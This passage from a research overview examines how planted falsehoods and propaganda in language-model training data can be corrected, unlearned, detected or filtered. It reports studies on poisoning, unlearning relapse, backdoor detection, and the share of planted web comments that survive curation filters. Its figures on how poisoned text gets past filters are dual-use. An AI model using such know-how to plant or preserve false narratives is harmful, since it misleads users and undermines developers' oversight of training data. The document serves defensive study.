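Starting from the same poisoned model, training on corrections worked much better than training on text that left the subject out. When Tian and Rizoiu gave the poisoned Qwen model true statements about the same countries for the same number of updates, it ranked the true capital higher in 163 of 165 comparisons. The corrected Llama and Gemma models gave the true capital in all 12 sentences. After training on another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the countries, neither reverted to the false capitals on any of 48 test questions. This is some evidence that a correction can last, although the additional training was short by commercial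 standards.

Correcting a planted falsehood did not reliably correct the decisions that depended on it. In the card game described earlier, which turns a model's yes-or-no answers into a choice among eight cities, the result depended on how the falsehoods had been planted. When the training data had kept the true statements alongside the false ones, the model picked the right card 88.8% of the time before correction and 82.7% after. When the false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Models never trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction.

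Before the correction, the poisoned models picked the right card 81 to 94% of the time. Afterwards they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the planted capitals were not driving these choices. Their yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The correction seems to have restored the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" while damaging the model's ability to use that fact in another kind of question. A developer who checked the repair only by asking for the capital would have missed the damage. This result comes from three runs of one small model. With a Llama model, the clean versions also got worse at the game after correction, so poisoning can't explain the decline there.

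The correction also left traces of the false capitals. In the version where the models had continued to receive true statements, the median log-probability margin in favor of the truth was about 5 for corrected poisoned models and 13 to 17 for clean models. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72.

A narrative is harder to correct than a single fact such as a country's capital, because someone has to work out which part of it to correct. The false story about the Australian bushfires combined a wrong number (183 instead of 24) with a wrong description (arrests for arson instead of charges over deliberately lit fires). Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the posts to change each separately. The model still asserted arson arrests in 58% of its answers when the posts had the right number but the wrong description,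 and in none when they had the wrong number but the right description. There were only 12 answers per version, but the difference appeared in all three runs. A fact-check that corrected only the number would probably have left the story in place.

The number also continued to influence replies after the models had mostly stopped repeating it. Replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 a quarter of the way through training to 3 of 48 at the end, but many switched to 133, which is also far too high. The team checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding how to respond. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. They also rose for models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the posts caused only part of the error.

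### Suppressing an answer or erasing its source

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a claim without replacing it. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model to make the unwanted text less probable. But the text can become less probable just because the model has learned to avoid certain words in reply to certain questions. The associations that produced the answer may remain, and later training may bring those words back.

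Researchers usually define real erasure by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted documents. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For any set *R* of possible models, it requires that:

Pr(retrained model is in *R*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model is in *R*) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures are equally likely to produce any given model, and no test could tell which one produced it. Nobody can check this condition directly for a large language model, so researchers test behaviour instead. One of the most revealing tests is to train the unlearned model a little more and see how much of the removed material returns.

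Much of the knowledge that unlearning appears to remove can return with further training. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned a set of facts until a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered none of the questions about them correctly. It then retrained the model on a tenth of those facts and tested it on the rest. In the worst case, the model's accuracy rose above 60%. Even harmless retraining brought back some of the knowledge in most of the unlearned models.

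Fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back forgotten material even when the text is about a different subject. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget 10 of 200 invented authors whose biographies it had learned. They then fine-tuned it either on other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the questions the model had unlearned. The second set consistently brought back more of the forgotten names, though it never mentioned those authors. The team counted only exact full names, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

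In an earlier benchmark, text on the same topic had appeared to be the main danger, but Yoon and colleagues point out that some sets of text had been given more training steps than others. When they gave every set the same number of steps, even meaningless filler text restored a model's answers about Harry Potter about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did. They also found that rewriting the unwanted questions in many forms before unlearning them partly solves the problem. If a developer removed a planted narrative using questions in a single format, a customer might therefore revive it by fine-tuning the model on unrelated questions in that format, though nobody has tested this on a narrative.

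Later edits can have a similar effect. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris from three small models, then removed two unrelated facts one after the other. In the clearest case, the error on the Eiffel Tower question fell from 8.9 to 4.9, compared with 0.05 in the original model. The probability of the right answer rose from about 0.01% to only 0.8%, compared with 95% originally, so the model would still almost never have answered "Paris". Another model showed an even smaller recovery in probability, and the third showed hardly any. The experiment is a reason to repeat tests after every edit, but it is much weaker evidence of relapse than the fine-tuning studies.

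*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that the relapses occur because existing methods mostly change the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. A method that targeted the weaker patterns resisted relapse better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports a method that resists relapse better than older ones, though not as well as retraining does.

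Relapse tests also need a clean baseline, because fine-tuning can improve a model's guesses about facts it never learned. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) therefore gives the same harmless fine-tuning to the unlearned model and to a model retrained without the facts. It counts as relapse only what the unlearned model recovers beyond the retrained model's improvement. The paper studies networks of linked facts instead of language models, but the same control would suit tests of planted narratives.

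### The pull of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models tend to drift back towards their pretraining, because it involved so much more data than later training. They call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, and a model of limited size has to divide its capacity among the texts it learned from. In their account, each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size.

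Suppose a developer now adds a small third dataset. The model fits both older datasets a little less well, but according to the theory, the smaller one suffers far more:

loss of fit on alignment data ≈ *k* × loss of fit on pretraining data, where *k* = size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, *k* is 1,000, and the same disturbance would damage the model's alignment roughly a thousand times as fast as its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

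They tested two predictions. The first was resistance, meaning that a model should be easier to push back towards pretraining than further away from it. They saved three snapshots of each model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the output of later ones, and later snapshots on the output of earlier ones. Training back towards the earlier snapshots gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable each snapshot's text is, so this is indirect evidence.

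The other prediction was rebound: a model trained further away from its pretrained behaviour should return to it faster. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples started out better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline levelled off after the initial drop. Rebound was stronger in larger models (the sizes tested were 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (between 2 and 3 trillion tokens).

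These experiments support a narrower claim than a general drift back to pretraining. The rebound tests used new data that pushed directly against the earlier fine-tuning, so they don't show what neutral text would do. The theory also pools all the data and ignores the order in which the model sees it, although the learning rate and later training clearly mattered in OLMo 2. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that reversion depends on more than dataset size, because the examples that differ most from what an aligned model would predict trigger more of it.

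Elasticity could help remove a planted narrative or help preserve it. If most of the pretraining text on a subject is accurate, elasticity should pull the model back towards the truth. If a campaign supplied most of the text on an obscure subject, elasticity would pull the model back towards the campaign's narrative, and a short correction during post-training might wear off. The experiments with false capitals partly test the first case, because the models had learned the true capitals in pretraining. Training on other subjects did not restore the true capitals, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, although this training was brief and covered far less than pretraining does.

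### Whether only retraining works

*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of DFRLab's claim that only full retraining can remove propaganda from a model. The researchers started with Llama-3 8B and tested it on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, of which it answered about 66% correctly. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and continued the model's pretraining on them. Then they applied three unlearning methods to the same passages without showing the model the correct facts.

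| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 65.8% |
| After training on false passages | 44.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 38.0% |
| After a method that pushes predictions away from the corrupted model's | 44.7% |
| After negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 63.9% |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each false passage as a rejected answer. Unlike in gradient ascent, its updates shrink as the passage becomes less probable, so it does less damage to the rest of what the model learned. NPO restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. In a similar run, it restored the correct answer to 73% of the questions that the false passages had corrupted, while gradient ascent restored only 21% and usually replaced the planted error with a different one. The corrupted model must still have contained the true facts, because NPO had no other source for them.

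So full retraining isn't always necessary, but the conditions here were favourable. Rezaei and colleagues knew exactly which passages to remove. They had trained only a small set of added parameters and used the same set for unlearning, which makes it easier to return to the starting point. The planted facts were also recent, whereas a model might train on trillions of other tokens after seeing a narrative in pretraining. They didn't check whether the false facts returned after further training, as happens with many other unlearning methods.

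NPO also failed in a harder test. The team took passages from Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five of the famous people, which gave the model a lot of confused information about them. Its accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the three methods raised it above 33%. A narrative spread over many differently worded articles might be more like this case than like a list of wrong birthplaces. The methods also recovered well-known kinds of fact, such as citizenship, much more often than obscure ones, such as causes of death. Unlearning can't restore the truth about an obscure event if the model never learned it.

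*Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes another method, for developers who save copies of a model during training. It uses an earlier copy to estimate how the unwanted documents changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change from the finished model. This takes far less computation than retraining, but the developer again needs to know which documents to remove.

Retraining has that weakness too. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that researchers often confuse. "Untraining" removes the effect of particular documents. "Unlearning", as the paper uses the word, removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from documents that nobody listed. Retraining without the listed documents achieves only untraining, so if a hundred other pages repeat the claim, the model will probably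 learn it again.

This matters because text spreads between sites. Most of the documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state-coordinated news, for example, came from other kinds of site. Full retraining is therefore neither always necessary nor always enough. It is still the standard for judging other methods, and no method that takes less compute has reliably matched it after further fine-tuning. But nobody has compared these remedies on a narrative planted during pretraining, which is the most important case, so DFRLab's claim remains untested there.

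### Claims that nobody has found

All of these remedies require the developer to know about the planted claim already. Correction requires the false claim and the true version, and unlearning requires the documents or at least good examples of them. Finding a planted claim that nobody suspects is a different problem, and success at correction is little evidence that it can be solved.

Removal is already difficult when a developer has found only some of the planted material. *Potion* (2024) describes earlier tests of leading unlearning methods in which only part of the planted data had been identified. One method had some success at removing the planted effect, but it severely damaged the model, and the others failed. The tests used triggers planted in image classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to language models.

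In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of roughly 800 language models with backdoors to study detection when a defender has the model's parameters but no training data, no clean model for comparison and no assurance that anyone has tampered with it. The defender has to recover the trigger, but still knows what kind of harmful behaviour to look for. A planted narrative has no trigger, could concern any subject and could look like an ordinary opinion.

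The job is easier for an investigator who suspects a particular campaign, because they can test whether a model trained on its pages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* found that one document was almost never enough. The basic test caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had read once, while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. But 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. That test used the original run as a baseline, which outsiders won't have for a commercial model. With an earlier public version of the model as the baseline, it took 87 pairs. The comparison documents also have to be the same kind as the suspected ones. When the researchers compared scientific papers that the model had never read with forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

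A positive result would show only that the model had been trained on the campaign's pages. Testing whether it had absorbed their story would require open-ended questions about the subject.

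## What filtering and added text can do before training

Developers have to know what someone planted in a finished model before they can repair it. Keeping planted text out of the training data would avoid that problem, and developers already discard most of what web crawlers collect. But they built their filters to remove low-quality text, so a well-written false account can get through.

### What quality filters measure

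The first steps of a curation pipeline, such as filtering by length and repetition and removing duplicates, catch a lot of spam because spam tends to be repetitive, badly formatted or copied.

Many developers then use a model to score the quality of what remains. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) rates each document on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops any that scores badly on even one. This step cut the corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. None of the four scores measures truth, and a propaganda article with a clear storyline could do well on all of them.

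A common alternative is a classifier that learns to distinguish a small set of trusted documents, such as Wikipedia articles or books, from ordinary web pages. According to Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an ideal classifier of this kind would give each page this score:

score = p(trusted) ÷ (p(trusted) + p(web))

Here p(trusted) is the probability of finding such a page among the trusted documents, and p(web) is its probability among ordinary pages. A page three times as probable among trusted documents as among ordinary ones scores 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, whether or not its claims are true.

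Nait Saada and colleagues found that models trained on the top-scoring pages did better on test questions but often got worse at predicting the trusted documents themselves. They conclude that the classifier helps mainly by removing noise, and that its quality score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such a filter favours accurate news. The researchers rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and ran it on about 9,900 articles from factually reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets' scores did not differ significantly, and with so many articles the test would probably have detected a large difference. Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored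 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Newer filters may behave differently, but this one gave political writing higher scores without measuring its accuracy.

### How many planted comments would get through

Graf and colleagues based their estimate for planted comments on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. The table breaks it down by stage, and the last column multiplies the shares up to that point:

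| Stage | Share passing | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so most pages failed for reasons unrelated to the planted text. The team also checked more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found no text ads, because the crawler saves a page before its ads load.

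The final figure of 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, so it isn't directly comparable with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, the finished corpus used to train Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues kept only about 15% of crawled pages even before removing duplicates, so planted pages could make up roughly 1% of the documents that remain.

The threat looks smaller for other reasons. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, usually a small part of a page, so they would make up a much smaller share of the text than of the documents. The estimate also assumes that a campaign reaches every page with comments. In a larger count, only about 23% of such pages let people post without an account. If a campaign reached only those pages, and they passed the filters at the same rate, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to 0.03% of crawled pages.

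When Graf and colleagues had a model paraphrase the planted pages, 65.3% of the planted claims survived, but only 34.3% of the documents kept both the claim and its question-and-answer form. In the team's larger models, planted text without conversational labels had no measurable effect after SFT. A claim that survives paraphrasing may therefore be less likely to survive post-training, although the team didn't test the two together. Paraphrasing isn't a complete defence, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some traits planted in fine-tuning data survive even when every document is paraphrased.

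Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers prepare training data. When extracting text, developers could separate readers' comments from the rest of the page, then drop them or filter them more strictly. They could also consider where a text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. Finally, they could compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could help by moderating comments and requiring accounts.

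Most of these measures would do little against a network like Pravda, which publishes articles on its own sites. Checking provenance would help, because a developer can block a list of known sites. But blocking misses copies that appear elsewhere, which is where most of the web text matching China's state-coordinated news was found.

The estimate also describes only one open pipeline. Commercial developers may crawl different sites and filter them differently, and outsiders can rarely tell what a developer removed. For example, DFRLab found no traces of the Doppelgänger operation in Llama. Meta may have filtered out the operation's content, but there could be other explanations.

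### Removing a subject altogether

The strongest case for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether removing certain scientific texts could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in midtraining. A less strict version used a classifier to avoid removing harmless documents from the midtraining data. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

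The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to specialist questions one at a time. On multiple-choice questions they beat chance but still did worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The team also trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not revive the knowledge either, because the filtered models had never learned it. The same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's activations when it processes unwanted material. This fits the evidence that harmless fine-tuning often revives knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove.

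O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training, is not very much. Someone determined to restore the knowledge could train a model for longer. The models also weren't post-trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering interacts with post-training.

When the team put a scientific abstract containing the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as unfiltered ones. A chatbot with web search could therefore repeat a propaganda site's story even if the chatbot's developer had removed every page of that site from the training data.

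The team also tried planting falsehoods to make the models even harder to retrain. They had Claude rewrite the papers from the relearning test with incorrect biology and added the results during midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, perhaps because the false papers taught them enough about the subject to guess better. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that changing each document separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs. If so, the failure fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that coherent accounts of an invented world implant beliefs better than isolated statements.

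### Why a narrative is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues could remove more documents than necessary without much harm to the model. A document with several specialist terms from virology is probably about virology, and a general-purpose model can do without many such documents. A narrative about a war has no distinctive vocabulary, because the same names, places and accusations appear in propaganda, in news reports about the war, and in articles that explain why the propaganda is false.

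A broad filter would therefore remove the rebuttals too, including the direct denials that seem to teach a model that something did not happen. It could also leave the model with little information about the war, and so more dependent on whatever a web search returns. A narrower filter would have to classify articles by what they claim. When planted text is rare, even a good filter can remove more legitimate documents than planted ones. Suppose that 10 million documents discuss a war and 1% of them contain a planted narrative. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others would remove 90,000 planted documents and 495,000 legitimate ones, and would leave 10,000 planted documents in the corpus.

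Removing nine-tenths of the planted text might not help much. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, using a tenth as much planted text reduced the shift in the base model only from 19.0 points to 18.7, probably because even the smaller amount contained millions of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another reason why filtering might not carry over to politics. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. They proposed this distinction to reconcile their results with less successful attempts to filter toxic text, and have not tested it directly.

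A planted narrative can involve both knowledge and propensities. An invented event that only one network of sites reports resembles specialist knowledge, so removing those sites might keep a model from learning it. Sympathy for a government is more like a propensity, because a model could acquire it from many articles that contain no false statements. Filtering may therefore work best against specific fabrications from known sources, which are also the easiest claims to correct later.

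### Adding text instead of removing it

Some researchers argue that developers should keep objectionable text and add material that teaches a model how to treat it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages for safety, then had a language model rewrite unsafe pages with more context. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also added conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and articles explaining the ethics behind the refusals.

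All the models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often they complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
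| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Immediately after safety training, all the models refused nearly everything. The differences between them appeared only after training on mathematics had weakened the effects of the safety training, so an earlier test would have missed them.

Maini and colleagues think filtering alone made the model less safe because it was never trained on unsafe text and so never learned how to respond to it. However, the safest pages may also have been less varied, and the refusals closely resemble the behaviour that the test measured. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on some of the filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

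In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text without rewriting it. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The base model trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5 for toxicity on a 100-point scale, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan data was the less toxic of the two, scoring 27.5 against 38.9. SFT gave it a much smaller advantage, 37.6 against 39.3.

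Li and colleagues explain this with measurements of the models' activations. Probes detected toxicity more accurately in a model that had seen a lot of toxic text, which suggests that the model represented toxicity more distinctly. Post-training could then suppress toxicity with less effect on everything else. But toxicity after DPO began to rise again when 4chan made up 20% of the data.

Tice and colleagues similarly found that adding positive stories about AI reduced misaligned choices more than filtering out discussion of AI did. But all three experiments concern model behaviour, and the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to change. Abusive language is also recognisable whatever its subject. Leaving a planted narrative in the corpus gives the model a clearer representation of it, but this helps the developer only if later training targets that narrative.

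For propaganda, the equivalent would be to keep the false account but add articles on what really happened, who spread the false version and why. Developers would have to deny the claim directly in those articles, because warning labels around an otherwise unchanged story did little in fine-tuning experiments. This might work well against a falsehood the developers know about, but it wouldn't protect against one they haven't noticed. None of these studies tested it on a political narrative in pretraining.

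### Who decides what counts as propaganda

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes filters that specify what to remove from filters that specify what to keep. A developer who removes known propaganda sites will miss campaigns that nobody has discovered. Keeping only trusted sources would exclude many of those campaigns, but also a lot of honest writing by people without access to established publications. Gururangan and colleagues found this kind of bias in the GPT-3 filter, which favored high school newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, although each factor had a modest effect on its own.

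Gururangan and colleagues argue that selecting text always involves a value judgement, so no corpus is truly general-purpose. On this view, leaving propaganda unfiltered doesn't make a corpus neutral, because the existing filters still favour some voices and a well-funded campaign can publish more than its critics. The researchers ask developers to document their selection criteria and look more carefully at what they exclude.

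The argument against filtering political viewpoints is that it gives companies, and governments that pressure them, a hidden way to control public debate. Readers can see that a newspaper is partisan and buy another one, but they can't see which articles are missing from a model's training data. The boundaries are also hard to draw fairly. Governments run some reliable broadcasters, private newspapers sometimes print official scripts, and an early report that looks like propaganda may turn out to be true. Filtering by provenance avoids some of these judgements because it depends on who published a text and whether they hid their identity, rather than on its politics. Someone still has to compile the list of publishers, and companies that sell such lists benefit when developers rely on them.

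*Language Models* (2023), a guide for non-specialists, also treats choosing better data as a matter of values. It expresses the hope that developers will adapt training data to different communities instead of assuming one universal standard. This would let a community decide what its model learns, but a government that controls its country's press could claim to be doing the same.

Li and colleagues would settle the question by experiment, choosing whichever mixture produces the best model after post-training. Such an experiment can show that a filter doesn't do what it was meant to do, as happened with Maini and colleagues' filter, but it doesn't settle which outcome to measure. Li and colleagues scored toxicity with an automated tool called Perspective. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which Perspective's judgements matched those of white, conservative, female annotators, who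 tended to rate African-American dialects as more toxic. People would probably disagree even more about how to score propaganda.

Adding approved text raises the same problem more directly, because it is a form of planting. Someone put the moral education articles and the positive stories about AI into training data so that a model would absorb them. Supporters can reply that developers are entitled to choose what their own models learn, whereas an outside campaign influences a model without its developer's knowledge. They can also argue that teaching a model that lynching was wrong is not comparable to inventing a war crime. Both replies have force, but the first would also justify a company planting flattering articles about itself. The second depends on agreement about the content, which is much harder to find on a current war than on lynching.

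Publishing the added text would let outsiders judge it. Maini and colleagues released theirs and proposed that every training corpus come with a report card on its harmful content. Commercial developers are much less open. *AboutMe* (2024), which examines ten common filters, notes that developers' descriptions of their data curation are sometimes too vague for others to replicate. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results.
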